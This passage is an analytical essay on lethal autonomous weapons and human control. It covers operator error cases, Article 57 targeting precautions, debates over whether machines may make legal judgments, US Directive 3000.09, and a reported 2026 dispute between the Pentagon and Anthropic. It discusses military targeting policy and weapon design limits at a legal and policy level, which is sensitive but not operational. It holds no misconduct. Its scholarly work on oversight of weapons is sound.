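A rule that stopped the ship from firing at any aircraft its computers identified as civilian would have saved the airliner. But an enemy could exploit this rule by making a warplane look like an airliner to the sensors, and the rule is only as reliable as the identification. In the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, the automated identification was wrong and crews were too ready to trust it. A general instruction to trust the computers would have made those shootdowns more likely, even though it would have saved the airliner.

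### Ramos and Cummings on human error

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon, once made the wrong decision with good information. In August 2009, his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour battle in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was tracking his patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his eyesight.

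Ramos accepts that software which compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he argues that a person should still make the final decision in close ground combat. Weapons that choose their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a city street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge such a scene by inferring intentions and reading social cues, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. Ramos thinks that more data and computing power will not enable software to judge these scenes as soldiers do.

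His mistake doesn't refute him, because a machine might have made more or worse mistakes. But it shows that agreement between several people is weak evidence if they share an expectation. Everyone on that ridge expected the enemy to approach, so they were likely to interpret any movement as hostile.

His argument is also stronger for people on the spot than for remote operators. A platoon leader can see how a street normally looks, call out to someone, or wait to see what they do. A drone operator may have one overhead image and 30 seconds to decide. If Ramos could misjudge the situation with scopes, radios, air support and his own men around him, a distant operator with less information could do so more easily.

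By contrast, Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argues in Technology and Society that live control often gives people tasks at which they are likely to fail. Her main example is from 1994, when two American F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had let the helicopters into the zone, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the fighter pilots, didn't know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

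Live control can also fail when the plan is wrong. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because faulty maps and a flawed review had led planners to confuse it with a warehouse about 500 yards away. Three journalists died. A pilot can call off such an attack if civilians appear, but is unlikely to discover that the coordinates are for the wrong building while flying the plane and watching for enemy missiles. Cummings therefore thinks the most meaningful control over offensive weapons comes before launch, so she proposed the certification that Heller prefers.

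Ramos and Cummings disagree less about present weapons than this suggests. Cummings wrote in 2019 that people still had to identify moving or unexpected targets, because computer vision was too unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, and repeated in 2025 that all drones need remote human supervision when uncertainty is high. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) recommends rigorous testing and governance instead of outright bans. Ramos and Cummings would presumably both want a person to check the target of the drone that hunts air-defence vehicles over farmland.

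Ramos and Cummings differ on whether this should ever change. Ramos believes that machines can't replace human judgment in close combat, however much they improve. Cummings holds that if autonomous weapons proved better than people at identifying moving targets, armies would be obliged to use them. Her position is easier to test, but a fair test would have to cover vehicle recognition as well as situations like the surrender, the stray bus and the sudden ceasefire, where the right response depends on understanding what has changed.

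Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can or cannot do after activation. This is reasonable given how often operators fail, but someone must still be able to stop a drone if a ceasefire begins after it has been activated.

To apply Cummings's test, an army would also need to know how often its own operators make mistakes. Error rates varied widely in the experiments, where people accepted from about 8% to 61% of the wrong advice they received. A drone that was wrong in 20% of difficult cases might therefore look much worse or much better than its operators, depending on which people the army tested and how much time they had.

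## Whether a decision about a target can be completed before launch

Because operators make mistakes, an army might prefer to settle every question about a target before it launches a weapon. Whether the law allows this depends mainly on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which lists the precautions attackers must take. Lawyers disagree about when attackers must finish taking these precautions and whether a human must take all of them.

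### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Jensen (2020) explains in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that this duty covers even unarmed self-driving vehicles.

The duties that matter most for timing are to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military, to refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires attackers to choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

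The duty of verification falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) recounts that Switzerland and Austria wanted to limit this phrase to senior commanders when states negotiated the protocol. Most states now read it more broadly. Britain's manual includes everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, if they have some discretion over how to carry out the attack. In the drone example, the phrase would clearly cover the commander, and probably an operator who can veto strikes.

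Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify their targets, so an attacker who makes an honest mistake has not necessarily broken the law. An early draft of this rule would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets properly. Britain objected that nobody could always do this, and states settled on the weaker wording.

States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, which would put the drone's confidence threshold just above 50%. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Sari thinks no fixed level is right, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Designers face much the same considerations when they set the drone's threshold.

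Until an attack begins, attackers must keep verifying that the target is a military objective. Britain's manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being one once the unit has moved elsewhere. An officer who put the building on a target list last week has to check again before anyone attacks it.

### The ICRC: assess every possible strike before activation

The ICRC claims that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Because an autonomous weapon by definition acts without human intervention after activation, the ICRC concludes that people can make this legal assessment only before activation. It therefore demands that commanders assess every possible strike before they activate the weapon.

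The ICRC therefore takes the unusual view that each engagement of a particular object is an attack that began at activation. If the commander activates the drone at 14:00 and it destroys three launchers by 16:00, the ICRC would count three attacks, all of which began at 14:00. It compares this to the law on mines, where a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons applies several of the usual rules on attacks when someone lays a mine, rather than when it explodes.

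The ICRC argues that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after the weapon is activated. It therefore wants people to be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. If they can't, the weapon should have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it.

The ICRC also rejects the excuse that a weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If the army could feasibly have used another weapon that let a person prevent civilian harm, the law may have required it to do so. The drone's makers therefore can't remove the duty to cancel an attack by leaving out the radio link.

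People may still be able to make legal assessments after activating an autonomous weapon, even though it doesn't need human intervention by then. The ICRC is therefore too quick to infer that all the assessments must come before activation. An operator watching the drone's video can still conclude that a particular strike would be unlawful, and the ICRC itself wants operators to be able to act on such conclusions. Its view is more convincing for a weapon like Harpy if nobody can contact it after launch.

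### Sari's four elements of verification

Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argues that a commander who has chosen only a category of target cannot finish verifying it before launch. He divides verification into four elements:

1. *Gathering information* about the possible target and the wider situation.
2. *Assessing the reliability* of that information, including how old it is and whether the enemy may have planted it.
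3. *Legal characterisation*, which means deciding whether the target meets the definition of a military objective and whether any rule prohibits attacking it.
4. *Individuation*, which means confirming that the object the weapon is about to hit is the one that the earlier steps were about.

In a planned NATO attack, different people work on a target at different times. Analysts find a possible target and collect intelligence about it in a folder. Others check the quality of the intelligence, and officers then use the folder to decide, with legal advice, whether the target is lawful. All this may happen weeks before the attack. Just before firing, somebody has to make a "positive identification", confirming that an actual building or vehicle is the target described in the folder. Sari considers verification complete only at that point.

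He bases this partly on the wording of Article 57, which refers to the objectives "to be attacked" rather than to types of objective. A commander may know that all mobile rocket launchers are military but still not know whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Courts have also looked at particular targets. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal required evidence about who the targets were in each incident and refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place.

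When activating the drone at 14:00, the commander can decide that enemy launchers are lawful targets, but there is no particular vehicle to identify until the drone finds one at 15:10. Sari therefore concludes that the duty to verify targets continues after launch, and that the ICRC is wrong to place the whole legal assessment before activation.

Sari is right that the commander hasn't singled out a vehicle, but a commander can sometimes know that every possible target is lawful without singling one out. If only enemy submarines could trigger a CAPTOR mine in a particular stretch of deep water, any vessel it attacked would be a military objective. Waiting for the mine to detect a submarine wouldn't change that legal conclusion. The commander of the drone over farmland can't know that every possible target is lawful, because lorries can also trigger the drone. The disagreement between Sari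 and the ICRC therefore matters less where the ICRC's strict limits actually exclude everything except lawful targets than where some doubt remains.

### Harpy and SPICE-250

Sari compares two ways of dividing verification between people and machines. One is based on Harpy, the Israeli munition that searches for radars. The other is based on SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael that recognises targets with a camera and machine learning.

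In normal use, a pilot assigns a target to each SPICE-250. But Rafael said in 2019 that users could decide whether the weapon may attack another target if it can't find the assigned one, and that a future version might choose this second target automatically. Sari imagines going further and sending such a weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows at launch.

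| Element | People, before launch | A weapon like Harpy | A weapon like the extended SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Choose the area and collect data on the types of target | Detects radar signals | Searches the area and detects possible targets |
| Assessing reliability | Decide how close a match must be | Compares each signal with a stored library | Compares each object with features it has learned |
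| Legal characterisation | Decide which categories are military objectives | None | None, unless it changes its own target profiles |
| Individuation | None, because there is no particular object yet | Settles on one radar and dives at it | Classifies the objects, ranks them, tracks the chosen one and confirms the match |

Sari considers Harpy's share of the work modest for two reasons. Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its signal, which he treats as the feature that puts the radar in the target category. It also attacks as soon as it confirms the match, so it doesn't have to track the target for long. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, Harpy breaks off the attack.

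However, a signal identifies the type of radar but not the army that owns it. Russia and Ukraine have both used the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, for example, so a library entry for one of its radars could match equipment on either side. In such a war, a commander could rely on Harpy to pick out an enemy radar only if they knew that no friendly radar of that type was in the area.

The extended SPICE-250 recognises vehicles by learned visual features. These are only a proxy for what makes a vehicle military, so how well the weapon singles out a target depends on how well the features fit. It must also track the vehicle it selects from detection to impact without switching to another. If two lorries and a gun drive under the same bridge, the weapon has to identify which of the vehicles coming out is the gun.

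Sari's third concern, again about online learning, is that a weapon adjusting its own target profiles may begin to redefine the category that people approved. This problem may not arise with the real SPICE-250, which Rafael describes as learning its targets' features before the strike.

### Weighing civilian harm before anyone knows the target

Proportionality is harder to settle in advance than verification. Suppose the drone's search area contains two launchers, one in an empty field and the other beside a farmhouse. Sari argues that nobody can weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage before the weapon has picked a target, because both depend on what the target is and where it is.

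The duty to choose, among targets of similar military value, the one whose attack would least endanger civilians raises the same problem. If destroying either launcher would help the army equally, the attacker should choose the one in the field. But the commander doesn't know where the launchers are, and a drone that fires at the first match never compares them.

Sari describes three ways to handle risks to civilians during an attack. The weapon can send what its sensors detect to a person, who then weighs the harm, but this slows the attack and requires a communications link. The army can instead leave the weighing to the weapon, though Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI can't make such judgments well enough. Or the army can program the weapon to hold fire whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This removes the need to weigh harm, but the weapon may rarely be able to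 fire. Avoiding all risk to civilian property as well would be even harder, because farmland also contains barns, fences and tractors.

A fourth possibility arises in simple surroundings. Proportionality concerns the harm that an attacker should *expect*, and a commander can sometimes put an upper limit on that harm in advance. Suppose the only civilian property in a stretch of desert is a few empty sheds. If destroying all of them would not be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the least valuable launcher, then a strike on any launcher there would be proportionate, and the commander doesn't need to know which one the drone will hit. This works only if the commander knows the worst likely harm, so it would fail in a district where buses and families come and go.

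The ICRC also recognises that users can't assess the harm from a specific strike in advance, which is one reason it wants to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians. It allows some flexibility in assessing the military advantage. If an army launches loitering munitions at several radars as part of an air attack on an enemy's defences, it may count what each strike contributes to the whole operation. But the operation must have definite limits, so an army can't justify a strike on one radar by its contribution to winning the war.

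### Whether a person has to make the legal judgment

If verification continues after launch, a person or a machine has to complete it. With an unsupervised autonomous weapon, no person has singled out the target before launch, and the weapon does this by itself. Sari argues that anyone who says machines may never make legal assessments must therefore conclude that every such weapon is unlawful. The ICRC and most states don't accept that conclusion, so Sari thinks they should accept that a machine may sometimes complete the assessment.

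Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves each step for people. The English text refers to "those who" plan or decide upon an attack, but the equivalent French phrase is not confined to human beings. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a person or object is civilian. Sari thinks a weapon can apply this rule by holding fire whenever its confidence is below a set threshold. People still have to judge whether that threshold is high enough, which is a question about the quality of the weapon.

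The argument from the French wording is weak, because its drafters in the 1970s were presumably not thinking of machines that plan attacks. Sari's point about feasibility is more useful. If a person could verify a target more reliably than the weapon, "everything feasible" includes having that person do it, other things being equal. The duty would not apply if waiting for a person meant losing nearly all the military advantage, as it would for a gun firing at incoming missiles. But it would often apply to the drone, because a parked launcher may stay in place for several minutes, which gives an operator with a working link time to look at it. On Sari's reading, the law doesn't require human approval in principle, but it may require it in many ordinary attacks.

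Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in the journal *International Law Studies* that no current rule requires human judgment in selecting and attacking targets. He points out that Greece and Germany have said the law of war requires some human control over these steps, while Britain has said that direct human involvement in every action may be neither practical nor desirable. He concludes from this disagreement that states have not accepted a general requirement.

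He then reads Article 57 clause by clause and finds that it requires an analysis without specifying who or what must carry it out. In his view, the law should require the best possible application of the rules, rather than the best that humans can manage. If a machine became better than people at distinguishing launchers from lorries, insisting on human judgment could lead to more civilian deaths.

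States' lack of agreement proves less than Jensen suggests. It shows that they have not adopted a new rule requiring human judgment, but the ICRC is arguing about what the existing rules mean. Courts and lawyers often have to interpret a text on which states disagree.

Jensen also uses an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot sets out to bomb an enemy position that a targeting team, including a lawyer, has already approved. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot never sees the target and does no legal analysis of it.

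Ekelhof's example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the person who fires must make every judgment, because it shows that other people can make the judgment earlier. But in the example, people have examined a *particular* enemy position and decided that it was lawful to attack. Nobody has done this for the vehicle that the drone finds at 15:10, and the example doesn't show that an attack can go ahead without that judgment.

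In practice, Jensen's view permits less than it may seem to. He accepted in 2020 that technology could not yet match human judgment, and he requires any autonomous weapon to be able to apply the rules on distinction and proportionality. It must also be able to cancel an attack in response to new information, whether from its own sensors or from outside. A drone that could recognise launchers but not judge the danger to a nearby family would fail his test unless people made up for that weakness. Jensen and the ICRC would therefore both object to sending it over a busy district unsupervised. The ICRC holds that a human must make the legal judgment, while Jensen would object only until the drone could make that judgment well enough.

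### The argument from discretion

Some critics think that even a very accurate autonomous weapon could not exercise the discretion that the law of war demands. Sari reports that Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti concluded in a 2016 book chapter that autonomous weapons are unlawful for this reason. Shany and Shereshevsky note that the argument draws on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers.

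Suppose a housing officer who can give emergency help to people in unusual need refuses everyone earning above a set amount without reading their applications. Many legal systems would treat this as a failure to use the power properly. The income rule might give the right answer 99% of the time, but nobody has considered whether the next applicant is an exception. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that decisions to use lethal force also require discretion in each case, which a rule set in advance can't provide.

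The drone's target profile is such a rule. The profile's designers may have thought hard about which vehicles to include, but they could not consider the particular vehicle the drone will find at 15:10. If the vehicle's crew are waving a white cloth, which may or may not mean they want to surrender, the drone can respond only as somebody programmed or trained it to.

Soldiers also follow rules set in advance, such as rules of engagement, and armies could not function if every soldier decided everything from scratch. The comparison with officials allows for this, because officials may usually adopt a general policy as long as they remain willing to consider exceptions. By analogy, a drone that normally follows its profile but has an operator who looks for exceptions would come much closer to meeting the requirement than a drone that nobody can stop.

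It is less clear that soldiers owe their enemies the same consideration that officials owe the public. An applicant for housing can explain why the usual rule should not apply, while an enemy crew usually can't explain anything to their attacker. The law of war also allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants who pose no immediate threat, without giving a reason for choosing one combatant over another. The argument therefore suits uncertain cases, such as a possible surrender, better than it suits a crewed, working missile launcher in an empty field.

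### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky think that even a weapon that handled all the uncertain cases correctly would lack a soldier's ability to decide not to kill someone who may lawfully be killed. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but doesn't require them to.

Their main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot, partly because he now saw the man as a fellow creature rather than a fascist. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected this and similar stories in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and in each one the law of war would have allowed soldiers to shoot.

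Even if these stories are evidence that people have compassion and machines do not, Heller points out that soldiers can also be cruel, and that anyone who counts the lives saved by compassion should also count the civilians whom soldiers deliberately kill. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by relying on choice instead of compassion. They value the possibility that a person will hold fire for any reason, even a whim, because it means that the attacker remains a person who makes decisions rather than a part in a machine, and that the person under attack is not certain to die.

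They also fear that wars would become more destructive. Armies now attack only some of the targets they could lawfully attack, while large numbers of autonomous weapons might attack all of them. This concern is reasonable, but commanders can limit the scale of attacks without a person watching each strike, for example by making a drone return after two strikes, which will leave most of the enemy's vehicles alone.

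Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that an operator should be able to intervene in the weapon's targeting decisions during an attack. In their view, good design and a careful decision to launch would not be enough. They add that the value of human choice could be outweighed if autonomous weapons greatly reduced the suffering in war, and that their argument would be weaker if engineers could build weapons that sometimes showed restraint, as people do.

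The first qualification has a large gap because it sets no threshold for how much suffering the weapons would have to prevent. Suppose that autonomous drones would kill 8 civilians in a campaign where supervised drones would kill 10. It is hard to see how the chance of an operator sparing an enemy soldier on a whim could justify two more civilian deaths. If both kinds of drone would kill 10, the argument for keeping the operator is much stronger, since doing so would cause no additional civilian deaths.

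Shany and Shereshevsky accept that this requirement is hard to find in the current law of war. They suggest deriving it from the principle of humanity or from the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that refers to "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". They find more support in human rights law. But they warn that states may ignore a duty derived from such general principles. When the ICRC used general principles to argue that soldiers must use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, important states and legal experts largely rejected its conclusion.

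### Artillery, mines and soldiers under fire

Artillery fire also carries out an earlier decision. A gunner who shells a trench from ten kilometres away can't see whether a soldier in it is holding up his trousers. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observe that people have lacked perfect knowledge of their targets since at least the invention of the catapult.

This is a strong objection to requiring control until impact, a requirement artillery could never meet, but a weaker one to requiring a decision about each target. The gunner's commander has chosen that trench and can still decide to spare it before the gun fires, and the shell lands soon afterwards. The drone's commander can refuse to launch the drone, but can't spare a particular launcher without knowing it is there. Two hours may also pass between the last human decision and the drone's strike.

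Mines are a closer comparison, because whoever lays a mine doesn't know who or what will set it off. The law has long allowed some weapons, such as mines, to act on decisions made much earlier. Sari thinks mines differ from Harpy because a mine waits for something to trigger it, while Harpy searches for targets and compares them with its library. The difference matters for defining autonomous weapons, but it doesn't make Harpy any less dependent on a decision made before launch.

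The history of mines also weakens the case for doing without live control. According to the ICRC, states agreed in 1907 that certain sea mines must become harmless when their users lose control of them. The 1996 protocol required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long landmines could remain active. Most states then decided that such precautions were insufficient for mines triggered by people and agreed to ban them in 1997, but the ban did not cover mines designed for vehicles. Experience with mines therefore supports stricter rules for weapons that attack people than for those that attack equipment, though attacking a crewed launcher means attacking both.

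Another reply is that soldiers under fire may have little freedom to choose. The crew of the USS Vincennes believed that an aircraft was about to attack them and had very little time to decide. An infantryman who sees a rifle pointing at him will probably shoot before thinking about whether he has to. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that soldiers face great pressure from their organisations and comrades, but argue that a person can still refuse. This is true, but it would be a mistake to compare autonomous weapons with soldiers who would all hold fire as Orwell did. Orwell's situation was also unusual, since the man holding up his trousers was running along a trench and posed no immediate threat to him.

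A remote drone operator may have more freedom than a soldier in a trench, because nobody is shooting at the operator. The operator could watch a launcher for a minute, notice its crew climbing out to wash, and wait until they had walked away before destroying it. An engineer could program the drone to wait in such cases, but only after thinking of them in advance. If the crew did something no engineer had anticipated, a person could choose to spare them only if that person was watching and could still stop the strike.

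## United States policy: judgment required, approval of each strike not required

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate sentence requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, the weapons' safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement. Neither sentence mentions approving individual strikes, and American policy does not require anyone to be watching when an autonomous weapon strikes.

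### Duties before and after launch

Designers and testers have the longest list of duties. The armed services must test each weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intends, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. Its screen must show the weapon's status and be easy for trained operators to understand. Before the weapon enters service, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct faults found in use.

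The directive partly addresses the problem of enemy crews who start covering their launchers with branches after a weapon has been reviewed. It requires the services to watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, even if nobody has altered the weapon.

Commanders must use a weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and approval. If officials approved a drone for hunting launchers in open country, a commander can't simply send it to look for lorries in a town. The services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgment.

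Most of these duties concern embedded judgment. The rules on screens and on procedures for switching functions off support control during an attack, but they help only if an operator is in contact with the weapon. The closest thing to a general duty of live control is one of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, repeated in the directive, which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It doesn't specify whether somebody must be able to do this while the weapon is in flight, so the Pentagon could argue that it complies by withdrawing a type of drone from service after a bad strike.

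### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These weapons need a second approval before they enter service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that its design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

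The directive exempts several kinds of weapon, depending on how the military intends to use them.

| Weapon and use | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a radar the pilot has selected | Not needed, because the missile is semi-autonomous |
| A Phalanx gun that fires at incoming missiles while its crew can stop it | Not needed, because it is a supervised defence of a crewed ship against objects |
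| A supervised gun that guards a base and selects people as targets | Needed, because the exemption for defensive weapons covers only equipment |
| An autonomous jammer that disrupts enemy radars | Not needed, because it uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| The drone that hunts air-defence vehicles | Needed, because it chooses its own targets and is not defending anything nearby |

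Treating "all launchers of this type" as a target group that the commander has selected does not exempt the drone from review. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

Supervised defensive weapons therefore face less scrutiny from senior officials than unsupervised ones, although the ordinary testing and legal reviews still apply. This is sensible if the crew can prevent serious harm. The directive defines supervision as the ability to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but a Phalanx crew may not have time to do that.

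A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also needs approval. Tan describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to engage or abort. Tan argues that the choice to let a weapon act alone matters as much as its technical ability to do so. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which they are *intended* to work autonomously. That wording leaves some doubt about whether a drone needs approval if it could choose its own targets but the military says it never intends to use it that way.

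The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be unable to pick new targets by themselves when communications failed. The 2023 exemption replaces this rule with the broader test about intended modes, so a drone meant to start choosing targets when the enemy jams it would need senior approval.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive barred waivers of the accompanying legal review. The current waiver clause doesn't repeat this exception, but another part of the directive requires the services to have lawyers review every autonomous weapon. A commander might therefore get a weapon that the three officials hadn't approved, but lawyers would still have to review it first.

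### Judgment without manual control

In its 2018 working paper, which describes an operator approving strikes by reflex, the US government also argues that taking control away from people can serve their intentions. It gives the example of an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Automation can also free operators from basic tasks, giving them more time to understand the wider situation.

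The collision system is a good example of a machine doing what people want without their live control, but it serves an aim that practically every pilot shares, which is to avoid the ground. Programming a weapon to carry out its users' intentions is much harder when those intentions depend on what the weapon finds.

The working paper calls the directive's wording a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), which the United States wrote for the Geneva expert group, is more specific. It lists, among the uses of autonomy, selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander or operator did not know about when activating the weapon, which is what the invented drone does.

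The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment in this sense means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. In its March 2026 note, it adds that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. On this reading, good design and a well-informed decision to activate the weapon can satisfy the policy without any human control during the attack.

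Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite a nonexistent requirement for a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service likewise corrects news reports claiming that American policy bans lethal autonomous weapons.

The 2018 paper also considers a case much like the 15:00 ceasefire. If the two sides negotiate a ceasefire after a commander has authorised an attack, a strike on the authorised target could be an "unintended engagement", a failure the directive is supposed to minimise. The main safeguard the paper cites is the rule that a weapon must complete its attacks within the time its commander intends, or else stop or request further instructions. That would protect the launcher crews if the commander had limited the drone to 15 minutes. But a jammed drone with orders to search until 16:00 would still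 be within its limits at 15:10, so the rule would not stop it.

### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the directive never explains what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. The objection about who determines it is only partly right, because the three senior officials have to verify that a new weapon allows enough judgment. But the directive gives them no test for what is enough, so two officials could cite the same sentence, one to approve the drone without a radio link and the other to reject it.

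The US government replied to this kind of criticism in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and setting. It pointed out that the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems can hit incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner. Tan reports that a 2016 American statement had already described the wording as deliberately vague for this reason. Horowitz and Kahn argue along similar lines in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. They say that autonomy is a spectrum and that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. They add that people decide whether to start a military operation and which targets to pursue before anyone uses a particular weapon.

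A single fixed level of human judgment would work badly. Ships could not defend themselves against a volley of missiles if a person had to approve every shot. But if the policy required only as much judgment as missile defence allows, a drone could search a city for targets with nobody able to check them.

However, this is an argument only against setting a single level. The Pentagon could set several, such as one minimum for guns that defend ships and a stricter one for weapons that search populated areas. Whether a weapon needs senior approval under the directive already depends on how it will be used. The US government also objected that technology would soon make fixed standards obsolete. That objection has been less convincing since June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to review the directive every year.

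Human Rights Watch has a weaker case when it criticises the 2023 version for deleting the word "control" in several places. One deleted phrase was about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties, such as hackers, and the new text still requires protection against their interference. The group also fears that the new, narrower definition of unintended engagements leaves out harm to civilians who were not the target, but the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

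Its complaint about secrecy is stronger. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, and in 2023 an official refused to discuss individual weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of waivers. These laws help legislators check how the Pentagon uses its discretion, though the public may still learn little.

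### The January memo and the dispute with Anthropic

In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to seek contracts allowing the Pentagon to use companies' AI for any lawful purpose. The memo left the judgment requirement in place. In late March, the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy and gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update.

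The January memo mainly affected who can build judgment into a weapon. If a company forbids customers to use its AI in autonomous weapons, it makes a decision before activation that limits what a weapon can later do. A contract that allows any lawful use removes that limit and leaves the decision to the military.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, supplied AI to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, but would not accept this policy for autonomous weapons. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from June, the company maintained that its technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

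On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts.

Anthropic's two objections concern different kinds of human involvement. The objection about reliability concerns the human judgment built into the weapon, because testers could in principle show that a later model is good enough. The demand that a human make the final decision is harder to classify. If "final decision" means activating the weapon, American policy already requires much the same thing. If it means approving each strike, Anthropic was asking for more control than the directive requires or a Phalanx crew has.

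Horowitz and Kahn blame the dispute partly on this sort of confusion, because Amodei's "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems" are different categories. They also doubt that large language models, the technology behind Claude, would add much to such weapons at present. A weapon needs software with a narrow, well-defined job, and using a general-purpose model would greatly increase the testing needed to prove that the weapon works. The more immediate issue was probably how far commanders should rely on such models when choosing targets.

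In June, the White House turned the position it had taken against Anthropic into a general policy. Under NSPM-11, national security agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Only the military would then be able to switch off a weapon during an attack. The policy also protects testing done before deployment, since a company that quietly updated a drone's software could invalidate the results.

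### AI that starts an action while a person monitors it

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how American forces choose what to attack. It did not publish the new version, but Bloomberg's reporters saw it. According to NDTV, the doctrine describes an expected shift from current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and progress by America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

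These passages are in a new chapter about the future, so they do not themselves authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

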